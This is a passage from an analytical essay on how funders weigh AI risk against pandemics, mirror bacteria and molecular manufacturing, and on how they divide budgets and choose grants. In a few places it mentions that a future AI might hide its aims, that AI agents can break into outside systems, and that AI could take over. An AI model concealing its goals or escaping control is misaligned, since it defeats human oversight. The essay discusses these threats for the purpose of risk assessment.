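Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, later produced a much more detailed assessment, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite. Gryphon estimated the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. The government ended its pause in 2017 and began to review proposals case by case.

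The two sides disagreed even though they had data on accidents. Their estimates differed by a factor of 40 million, about ten times the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report on AI. The comparison is a little unfair because Fouchier was estimating the risk at one unusually well-protected laboratory. Even so, accident records cover only the steps that have happened often enough to count, and people can still disagree about the other steps.

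When people disagree about a biological risk and have identified the source of the disagreement, they can investigate most of the disputed factors directly. For example, regular testing of laboratory staff would show how many infections go unnoticed. Funders have no equally direct way to find out whether an AI system far more capable than today's would hide its aims.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also compared the experiments with other ways to fight influenza, such as better surveillance and vaccines. They argued that the relevant benefit was what the experiments would add beyond those alternatives. A funder has to make the same comparison between AI safety and other causes.

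### What it would cost to reduce the risk of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to compare preventing extinction with ordinary biosecurity work. They considered a programme, costing about $250 billion over a century, to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank expected such improvements to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the programme would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because an attacker would probably design the pathogen to defeat medical defences.

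They estimated that risk in three ways. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the participants' median estimates were 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 and 0.05% for extinction from a natural one.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie based another estimate on Gryphon's work. Allowing for deliberate misuse and for research outside the United States, they put the chance of a pandemic from such research at 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction or something comparable, a figure they called somewhat arbitrary.

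The remaining method extrapolated from past attacks and wars. Studies of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons suggest that attacks ten times as deadly are about a third as common. If that pattern continues far beyond the recorded attacks, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that a disaster of that size would end in extinction. They made a similar calculation for wars.

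| Method | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, counting 1.6 million years of future people | Cost per life-year with a 5% annual discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

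The highest risk in the table is 12,500 times the lowest. The method based on past attacks may also overestimate the risk from terrorism. It counts one attack a year as if each killed at least one person, but only one of the 42 listed incidents killed anyone.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that preventing extinction was at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity work, but that does not make it better than other causes. If a malaria grant saves a life for $5,000 and each life saved adds 50 years, it costs $100 per life-year. When future people count fully, preventing extinction costs far less than that under both the survey method and the method based on past attacks and wars. With the discount, the malaria grant is at least 13 times as cost-effective under every method. The case for preventing extinction by disease therefore depends on the value of future people about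 as heavily as the case for reducing AI risk does.

But better health systems also prevent ordinary pandemics, while most AI safety grants have no comparable benefit. Influenza pandemics since 1918 and Covid-19 have together killed roughly 75 million people. If another century were as bad, preventing a fifth of those deaths would save 15 million lives at about $17,000 each. That is over three times the cost of saving a life from malaria, but far below the $10 million value that US agencies place on a life. A government could therefore justify the programme even if it didn't believe in engineered pandemics. A donor who wants to do better than malaria grants would need a cheaper programme, or would have to count the possible deaths from engineered pandemics too.

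### Whether a disease could kill everyone

Thorstad has criticised claims about biological extinction risk as well as claims about AI. He thinks proponents of the biological claims offer too little evidence for estimates as high as Ord's 3%, and that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods do not provide it. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach isolated islands and remote settlements, overcome any natural resistance, and keep spreading while governments closed borders and people avoided one another.

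Millett and Snyder-Beattie list many of the same obstacles. They reply that disease has occasionally wiped out species, including a rat on Christmas Island, and that European diseases helped kill up to 98% of some Native American peoples. Those epidemics involved several diseases at once, and some people still survived. The epidemics are good evidence that disease can destroy a society, but weaker evidence that it can destroy a species spread across the world.

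For funders who count only people alive today, Thorstad's objection hardly weakens the case for prevention, because a pandemic that kills 99% of those people is almost as bad as extinction. The objection is more serious for longtermist funders, because survivors might eventually rebuild. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought an engineered pathogen was about 80 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors.

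Some biosecurity researchers say they cannot publish their most convincing scenarios because an attacker might use them. The concern is reasonable, but withholding the scenarios means a funder has to rely on evidence it has not seen. The funder can ask a few trusted outsiders, including at least one sceptic, to read the scenarios in private and report how much the scenarios changed their estimates of the risk.

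### Trials of AI help for novices

The two causes overlap where AI might help people make biological weapons. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop such weapons. Unlike an AI takeover, this danger includes a step researchers can test with a controlled trial.

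*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

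The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but not strong evidence that they gave no help. Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to rule out a doubling of the success rate. People with AI also tended to get further through the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

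AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems and found that those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

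One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which a chatbot cannot easily teach. Another is that the models gave bad instructions. A later analysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Better models can correct wrong advice more easily than they can make up for a user's lack of manual skill, so the explanation matters for forecasts. Models have improved greatly since the trial, and funders should not assume that its result holds for current systems.

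The trial also shows how much one result can change expert opinion. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst. But experts did better than superforecasters in the tournament's early results on AI progress, so a funder has no general rule about which group to trust.

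The forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made success five times as likely. A grant that removes a fixed share of this risk would be worth more than three times as much at 0.7% as at 0.2%, which is a good reason to pay for new trials as models improve.

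A funder that compares AI risk with pandemic risk also has to avoid counting the same disaster twice. A pandemic that a terrorist designs with an AI model's help could appear in estimates of both risks. The funder can include it in either estimate, as long as it isn't in both.

### Biosecurity budgets in 2026

Coefficient Giving decided to expand its biosecurity work quickly in 2026. In a message in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that spring, it said it expected to direct more than $100 million to the field that year, having previously awarded hundreds of millions in total. It attributed the expansion to rapid advances in AI and biotechnology, and warned that the time left to reduce the risk might be short. The sum is about a tenth of what it expected to direct to AI. The amounts depend partly on how many good projects each field can offer, so the ratio does not mean that it considers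 AI ten times as important.

Coefficient Giving invited these proposals after Hong and colleagues had published their trial. This is defensible, since forecasters lowered their estimates only slightly in response to the result, and it provided little evidence about future models. But it means that part of the biosecurity budget now depends on the same forecasts of AI progress as the AI budget, so a funder that doubts those forecasts should doubt both budgets.

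In late 2026 Britain also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant both to speed up the search for medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

The grants Coefficient Giving wants to make differ in how much they rely on speculation. Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air would reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, whether they came from an animal, an accident or an attack. Research on how AI models could help an attacker is useful mainly if the models become good enough to give significant help. A funder that is unsure about AI can therefore support protective equipment and cleaner air with more confidence than this research, although it still has to check whether they save lives as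 cheaply as its other grants.

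## Comparing the case with mirror bacteria and molecular manufacturing

A funder that acts on a conceptual argument about AI should take equally good arguments about other technologies just as seriously. Coefficient Giving has examined two technologies that do not exist yet but that people have argued could each cause a global catastrophe. Molecular manufacturing would use machines to build objects atom by atom, and mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. The foundation set molecular manufacturing aside in 2015, but by 2024 it was paying for work on mirror bacteria.

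### Drexler's nanofactories

Eric Drexler made molecular manufacturing famous with a popular book in 1986 and a technical one, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. He imagined a desktop "nanofactory" that would take in common elements such as carbon and oxygen, move reactive molecules into place, and build whatever a data file described. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), he proposed that such systems could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

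Nanofactories could also make more nanofactories. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, calculates in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month.

This growth is also the main source of danger, because a country or a small group could quickly mass-produce drones, or centrifuges for enriching uranium. Phoenix feared that a country about to fall behind might attack first. The best-known fear is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines consume the Earth's resources. Drexler said this could not happen by accident, and both men thought weapons were a more likely danger and would come sooner.

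### What the 2015 investigation found

Nick Beckstead, who wrote up the investigation, had worked with Drexler at Oxford. He relied mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler and Phoenix, and did not try to resolve the physics questions himself.

Earlier reviews had not settled the question either. In 2006 the US National Academy of Sciences gave it four pages in a report requested by Congress. The academy identified no specific flaws in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems, and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, although its brief remarks seem to concern Drexler's older idea of a machine that could assemble almost anything.

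The five interviewees generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle, but they disagreed about how and when. Drexler and Phoenix said that a version powerful enough to be dangerous might take only a decade if people invested heavily and agreed on a route. The other three expected it to take longer. One of them, Philip Moriarty, a physicist who studies how to move atoms with the tip of a microscope, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014) that the technology would probably work for only a narrow range of materials. He thought that researchers might be able to build tiny three-dimensional particles atom by atom in about 30 years, and that advanced manufacturing was extremely unlikely before then. Another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted that anyone could get from soft, biological components to hard machines, as Drexler hoped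 to do.

Beckstead listed four things a philanthropist could do:

- Organise meetings and studies to reach agreement on whether the technology is feasible.
- Pay for policy research, for example on arms control.
- Fund the technology itself and try to steer it in a safer direction.
- Monitor progress and act later.

Each option had a drawback. Earlier attempts to reach agreement had run into difficulties, and policy research might achieve little without agreement. Jones thought that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field of molecular manufacturing, but this could also make the danger arrive sooner. Monitoring alone would not reduce the risk. Drexler knew of no technical safety research agenda like those for AI, though he suggested designing nanofactories that could make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons.

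### Why it did not become a priority

When Open Philanthropy ranked global catastrophic risks in 2015, it said a risk might rank low either because a massive disruption within a century was highly unlikely or because its staff had found fewer useful things to do that others were not already doing. The second reason seems to fit molecular manufacturing better. The staff thought its use in a global war was plausible but highly uncertain, and they had heard no strong ideas for reducing the risk. They rated the overall risk as medium, compared with high for AI.

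80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, argues in its profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that the problem is less urgent because little money is going into the technology. It also expects warning signs, such as companies forming to develop the technology, and thinks that work done now may be too early to have any effect.

Open Philanthropy knew both facts in 2015 but used them differently then. The lack of attention from governments and donors was one of its reasons for investigating. Its interviewees expected that someone watching closely would notice dangerous progress unless a government ran a secret project, but Beckstead listed how much warning there would be as an open question. Presenting the later explanations as the original reasons for the decision would be wrong.

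The technology's low probability does not by itself justify the decision. 80,000 Hours cites a guess by Ben Snodin of Rethink Priorities that advanced nanotechnology has a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040. Snodin called the guess unstable and put the chance that the technology is possible at all at anywhere from 20% to 70%. If it has a 5% chance of arriving, and a 1% chance of killing everyone if it does, the total risk is 0.05%, about an eighth of the superforecasters' estimate for AI. A $10 million grant would then need to reduce the risk by one part in 2,000 to save 2,000 lives, as many as the hypothetical malaria grant.

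That might be achievable in such a small field, since Phoenix estimated that worldwide spending on molecular manufacturing was only about $1 million a year. But if the grant is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however neglected the field is. The 2015 decision is defensible because nobody had shown that money would help.

Open Philanthropy had similar doubts about AI and made grants anyway. It had better reasons for optimism about AI, because many researchers in the field had signed the 2015 open letter calling for safety research, and research agendas already existed. By contrast, Moriarty said it would probably be hard to find nanoscientists who took the risks of nanofactories seriously.

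### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, which are mirror images like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would build its proteins from right-handed components and its DNA from left-handed ones. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one.

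In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against doing so in the journal *Science*. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, reasoned in six steps:

1. Feasibility: chemists can already make some large mirror-image molecules, and other researchers are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Progress in both fields could make a mirror bacterium possible.
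2. Growth: many ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror images should be able to as well.
3. Immune evasion: immune systems rely heavily on the shapes of molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies.
4. Infection: bacteria often get through the skin or the gut, and a healthy immune system normally kills them. If it failed to, they could multiply and might kill their host.
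5. Spread: many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror ones.
6. Irreversibility: drugs or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could treat the whole environment.

The case for concern about mirror bacteria starts with a forecast by Adamala and colleagues that creating them would take at least a decade, large investments and major technical advances. Much of the rest of the case extends known biology to an organism that nobody has observed. The individual biological observations are good evidence that the danger is possible, but weaker evidence about how a whole mirror bacterium would behave.

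The group's two publications also differ in how strongly they state the conclusion. The article says its authors cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. The longer *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* calls it "plausible, even likely" that sufficiently robust mirror bacteria could spread unchecked. One member of the group, the biochemist Michael Kay, said there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience's *What Are Mirror Bacteria and Are They a Threat to Humanity*.

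The warning is more credible because most of the group had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, and some had hoped to create them. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that their own analysis changed their minds. They also published their reasoning in a 299-page report, so other scientists can examine it, which they can't do when biosecurity researchers keep a scenario secret.

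### How sceptics replied

The US National Academies held a workshop on the subject and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Slides from a National Academies workshop give reasons to doubt that mirror bacteria would spread. Researchers have made few comparisons of how well organisms grow in a mirror environment, so nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would have an advantage in the wild. Many single-celled predators also eat bacteria indiscriminately and may eat mirror bacteria too.

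According to KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), British scientific advisers said that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

These objections make the worst outcome less likely but not negligible. If a sceptic gives each of the last five steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of catastrophe once someone builds and releases a robust mirror bacterium is about 3%.

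Researchers can also test several of the disputed steps without building mirror bacteria, for example by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which is an advantage over the power-seeking argument about AI. However, no experiment can remove all the uncertainty, because the decisive test would require building the bacteria and so creating the danger.

### Why a ban looks cheap

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought this would mean giving up few benefits. Mirror molecules could be useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) describes broader hopes, including more stable medicines and long-term information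 storage.

How much risk is worth taking depends on the benefits. As a rough example, suppose mirror bacteria would bring benefits worth $100 billion, which equals 10,000 lives at the $10 million per life that US agencies use. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected harm of creating the bacteria exceeds the benefits when the risk is above one in 800,000. Even someone who finds the warning unconvincing would struggle to be confident that the risk is lower.

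If advanced AI brought benefits worth $1,000 trillion, several years of the world's economic output, the threshold would rise to 1.25%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. The same reasoning can therefore support a ban on mirror bacteria while leaving informed people divided over whether to stop AI.

### Who paid, and what governments have done

Open Philanthropy helped to fund the original analysis. Along with the Sloan, Packard and Moore foundations and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, it then supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises discussions of the risk. A funder already worried about biological catastrophe therefore helped to pay for the main evidence for this risk, which makes outside review more important. But the J. Craig Venter Institute, whose founder co-wrote the analysis, says that it and its staff received no funding related to the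 research.

Some funders have acted without waiting for laws. ECOticias reports that two donors, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Sloan Foundation, have ruled out paying for any attempt to make mirror organisms, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

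International bodies took up the issue in 2026. The World Health Organization published *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) in February. In March, according to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from biosecurity organisations, reports that the British government promised to work towards identifying and reducing the risks. An American and a Chinese organisation also jointly stated that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. Scientists and policy specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss next steps. Most of this activity has produced statements and plans rather than binding rules.

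One dispute concerns how long governments can wait. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that there are few reliable early warning signs and that containment may become impossible as soon as the first organism exists. It recommends that the United States work with China and promise never to develop mirror life itself. But Adamala and colleagues describe several difficult, expensive steps that regulators could control, such as producing a complete set of mirror genes. Open research on those steps should give some warning, although a secret project might not. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection would help with monitoring, but may come too late to prevent harm if the organism has already escaped.

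### Whether the two decisions are consistent

Mirror bacteria and molecular manufacturing looked similar in several ways when the foundation considered them. Neither existed, both seemed at least a decade away, and few people were working on the risks. The foundation can still defend treating them differently. Opponents of mirror bacteria made a clear request that nobody build them, and granting it would mean giving up little. A ban on molecular manufacturing might sacrifice cheap goods and better medicine, and nobody had a convincing alternative to a ban.

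The case for acting early is also stronger for mirror bacteria than for molecular manufacturing. A single escaped organism could multiply, whereas most of Beckstead's interviewees expected nanofactories to develop through visible stages. The main exception is Phoenix's scenario of a secret government project, and a funder that takes it seriously has less reason to wait.

Expert support for prioritising mirror bacteria is less independent of funders than it appears. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the analysis that turned scattered concerns about mirror life into a warning from 38 scientists. In a 2015 investigation, it had suggested a similar effort to establish whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but did not make that effort a priority. Such an effort might have found that the danger was remote. Still, a funder should not count the lack of an expert consensus heavily against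 one risk if it has paid to develop a consensus on another.

### The four risks compared

| Question | AI | Engineered pandemics | Mirror bacteria | Molecular manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the dangerous capability exist? | Not for a takeover, but AI agents can already break into outside systems | Partly: laboratories have made bird flu spread between ferrets | No; at least a decade away, by a 2024 estimate | No; scientists disagree about dates and feasibility |
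| Has anyone demonstrated the mechanism? | Partly, in tests and real incidents | Yes for disease spreading and killing, no for extinction | Only parts of it, such as weak immune responses to mirror proteins | Only simple molecular machines, no nanofactory |
| Is there a historical record? | Incidents, but no catastrophe | Natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and a few attacks | None | None |
| How much is invested in developing it? | Vast commercial sums | Little that is known for weapons, much for related biology | Little directly; the warning's authors knew of nobody pursuing it | About $1 million a year in 2014 |
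| Who gains from going ahead? | Developers, users and governments | Attackers; patients and researchers gain from related biology | A few researchers and perhaps drug makers | Potentially manufacturers, patients and armies |
| Can people stop it early? | Hard, because companies and countries compete | Partly, through safer laboratories and controls on materials | Probably, if the main scientific powers cooperate | Perhaps, if development is public |

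The last three rows explain much of the pattern in funding. AI attracts so much investment, and benefits so many people, that a donor who waits may lose the chance to influence it. Few people support creating mirror bacteria, so relatively small grants for research and meetings might prevent the bacteria from ever being made. In 2015, molecular manufacturing had no fast-growing industry, and donors had no clear way to make the technology safer.

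The historical record explains much less of the difference in funding. Engineered pandemics have the most relevant history, and Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity above AI in 2015, but Coefficient Giving now expects to direct about ten times as much to AI as to biosecurity. Faster AI progress could justify the change, but the table contains no probabilities or estimates of what grants achieve, so it cannot show that ten to one is the right ratio.

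The first three rows also don't explain why the foundation chose AI over molecular manufacturing. In 2015 no AI system could threaten humanity, researchers had not seen one break into outside systems on its own, and there was no record of comparable incidents. A funder that required a good answer in any of those rows would have rejected both causes and started late on AI. The foundation relied instead on forecasts of AI progress, the interest of AI researchers and a belief that early safety work could help.

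Molecular manufacturing may deserve another look for the same reason. Open Philanthropy (2016) discussed it again with Drexler and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, but Snodin estimated that only about one person worldwide was working full-time on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. 80,000 Hours notes that automated research could bring the technology much sooner, but might also make current safety work irrelevant. A funder could pay for a short review of the obstacles Moriarty listed in 2014, such as correcting errors and building larger objects, and decide in advance how much progress on them would justify a grant.

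## Dividing the budget and choosing grants

A funder that accepts the case for reducing AI risk still has to decide how much of its budget to spend on AI and which projects to support. Coefficient Giving divides its budget using worldview diversification, which means spending significant sums on work supported by each of several sets of moral and factual assumptions, instead of backing only the most convincing set. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four of these worldviews. One prioritises measurable gains in human wellbeing, one prioritises preventing global catastrophes, one prioritises scientific and technological progress, and one prioritises animals as well as people.

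### Reasons for dividing the money

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) begins with the case against dividing a budget. GiveWell estimated at the time that its top charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against cages produced the equivalent of a year of life for a hen for about one cent. The campaigns therefore did 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, and no good if hens' suffering doesn't matter. The two causes would be equally good only if a hen's year were worth almost exactly a ten-thousandth of a person's. One of them is probably far better than the other, so a funder that doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing could spend its whole budget on its best guess.

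Karnofsky's main reply was that returns diminish. He guessed that once a cause like AI risk was receiving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. Spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving it all to the best one achieves 2 × 5 = 10. Concentrating the money is better only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

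The longtermist figures given earlier make the example AI grant more than 100,000 times as cost-effective as malaria prevention, so a funder that took them literally would not diversify. Karnofsky did not take such figures literally, and he thought the plausible worldviews had roughly similar expected value. He also guessed the level of AI spending at which returns would diminish, and expected that guess to hold for about a decade. But Coefficient Giving's AI spending is now far above that level, and its staff still see dozens of projects that nobody has started.

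Another reason for dividing the money is fairness between moral views. Karnofsky imagined people with different values making an agreement before knowing which of them would be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the others should spend some of their money on each person's most important causes. On his assumption about returns, the rich person would achieve about half as much for their own favourite cause, but the other causes would gain far more.

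Coefficient Giving now treats moral disagreement as the most compelling reason for dividing its budget. It doubts that any neutral scale can compare animal suffering, human lives today and the long-term future. It therefore allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it will not do the most good by any single standard. Moral disagreement is a better reason for dividing money between people and animals than between malaria and AI. Two donors who both want to save as many lives as possible may disagree about AI because one believes the experts' 3% estimate of the risk and the other believes the superforecasters' 0.38%. Averaging the two estimates addresses this factual disagreement more directly than giving each donor's cause a share of the money.

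The remaining major reason to divide a budget is option value, the benefit of being able to change course. Coefficient Giving has made AI grants since 2015, so it already had experienced staff when it decided to expand that work in response to faster AI progress. A foundation that had funded only malaria work in those years would have had to hire staff first. Small donors get little of this benefit, and Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification even to someone giving $100,000 a year.

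### Sempere's objection to fixed shares

Neither account gives a formula for the shares, and a funder might simply keep them the same every year. The researcher Nuño Sempere, in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that this wastes money, because it makes the funder value the same outcomes differently from one year to the next. Suppose a funder with fixed shares has these options for its last $10 million in each of two years (the numbers are invented):

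| Year | If spent on AI | If spent on malaria | What the fixed shares pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extinction risk falls by 3 in a million | 2,000 lives saved | AI |
| 2 | Extinction risk falls by 4 in a million | 1,600 lives saved | Malaria |

In year 1 the funder acts as if lowering the risk by one in a million is worth at least 667 lives, and in year 2 as if it is worth at most 400. Over the two years it lowers the risk by 3 in a million and saves 1,600 lives. If it had made the opposite choice each year, it would have lowered the risk by 4 in a million and saved 2,000 lives for the same money.

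One fix is to let worldviews trade funding, as if each had its own representative. Sempere objects that the exchange rate would depend on who negotiates best. He prefers that funders estimate the relative value of progress in each cause, then move money until the last dollar does equal good in every cause and every year. He admits such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative longtermist work. An estimate for an AI grant can easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so a funder may be unable to distinguish 3 in a million from 4 in a million.

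In this example, the funder could more simply let each cause save money for a better year or borrow from a later one, without comparing AI with malaria. The AI programme would save its $10 million for year 2, and the malaria programme would spend its year 2 money early. This works only if the funder can foresee which year will be better for each cause. A 2017 Open Philanthropy plan that Sempere criticises already allowed part of this approach, since each pool of money would have had its own standards for granting now or saving.

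Rethink Priorities objects to setting shares by cause at all. An excellent project can miss out on funding because the rest of its cause looks weak, and shares based on past results can become outdated as the best opportunities receive funding. The organisation wants funders to compare specific projects across causes instead. That would help with projects whose effects researchers can measure, but for AI grants it has the same problem as Sempere's repair.

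### What counts as a good AI grant

A grant from the AI budget has to meet a minimum expected return per dollar, known as the bar. In 2016, Open Philanthropy staff tried to roughly compare grants with giving cash directly to poor people. When they couldn't, they often asked whether a grant was reasonably likely to strengthen an important part of the field. They set a lower bar for causes that seemed especially promising or neglected. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker explains that some organisations could do good with more money, but not enough per dollar to qualify.

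Funders who ask whether a grant strengthens the field will tend to favour training programmes and new organisations. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives a reason to fund these early, since growth then has time to compound. Mowshowitz (2025), however, gave low priority to developing talent in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, because he saw plenty of direct work to fund and expected other donors to pay for training. He acknowledges that this choice becomes harder to defend if employees of AI companies are about to give away large sums, since the field will need people to put that money to use.

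Funders also tend to prefer grants that would be useful in many scenarios. Suppose one project would lower the risk by 8 in a million whatever kind of AI arrives, while another would lower it by 20 in a million, but only if superintelligence arrives suddenly. The second project is better only if the chance of sudden superintelligence is above 40%. A funder that can't say whether that chance is 10% or 60% has good reason to choose the first. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* takes the opposite approach and concentrates on delaying or averting unaligned superintelligence. This narrow focus is consistent with its author's forecast that unaligned superintelligence is the default outcome, but it depends heavily on that forecast.

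Funders can imagine a grant's best case to judge whether an unlikely success would be large enough to justify the cost. *Our grantmaking process*, from ARM Fund, which aims to reduce AI risk, gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments will probably ignore but might adopt. This applies hits-based giving to a single grant, but funders also need to consider the worst case. If the proposal has a 5% chance of lowering the risk by 60 in a million, it seems to offer an expected reduction of 3 in a million. If it also has a 10% chance of provoking a bad law that raises the risk by 20 in a million, the expected reduction falls to 1 in a million.

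### Three ways of selecting grants

Coefficient Giving relies on specialist staff to choose grants. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator usually finds a possible grantee and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months on the proposal, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, and then seeks approval from senior leaders. A funding partner makes the final legal decision, but it has funded over 99.5% of the grants that reached it, so the selection effectively happens inside Coefficient Giving. Most grantees later hear from their investigator about every six months, and renewal depends partly on what they have achieved.

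Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, explains in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that investigators change proposals, for example by making the second half of a grant conditional on reaching certain milestones. This limits the loss if a project goes badly. Investigators also think up new organisations and look for founders to run them.

This method takes a lot of time from skilled people. Hazell roughly estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time, and he regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough wait too long or fail because nobody could assess them. Strong proposals may also be scarce. When Open Philanthropy checked what it was missing in technical AI safety, Peter Favaloro, one of its grantmakers, was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

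The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses temporary evaluators, called recommenders, to advise Jaan Tallinn on his giving. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that each recommender states how much they value each further dollar to an applicant. This value usually falls as the applicant gets more. Tallinn makes similar judgements about how much money each recommender should direct. Software then hands out the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender whose next dollar Tallinn values most, and then to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most.

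Suppose three recommenders value the first dollar to a risky project at 10, 0 and 0, and the first dollar to a safe project at 4 each. Averaging these values would rank the safe project first, at 4 to 3.3. Under the fund's method, the first recommender's money goes to the risky project until she values another dollar there at 4. If that value falls steadily to zero at $500,000, the risky project gets $300,000 before she gives the safe one anything.

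The 2025 results show how much one group's enthusiasm can matter. The fund recommended about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mostly as a promise to match other donations. Three recommenders focused on freedom accounted for 97% of that, and the six in the main group for only $46,000. In 2024 the institute's total had been $54,000. Its needs may have changed, but many of the recommenders were also different, and an applicant can't easily plan around swings that large. The fund does give some weight to average opinion through a simulated recommender, which accounted for about a tenth of the money in 2025.

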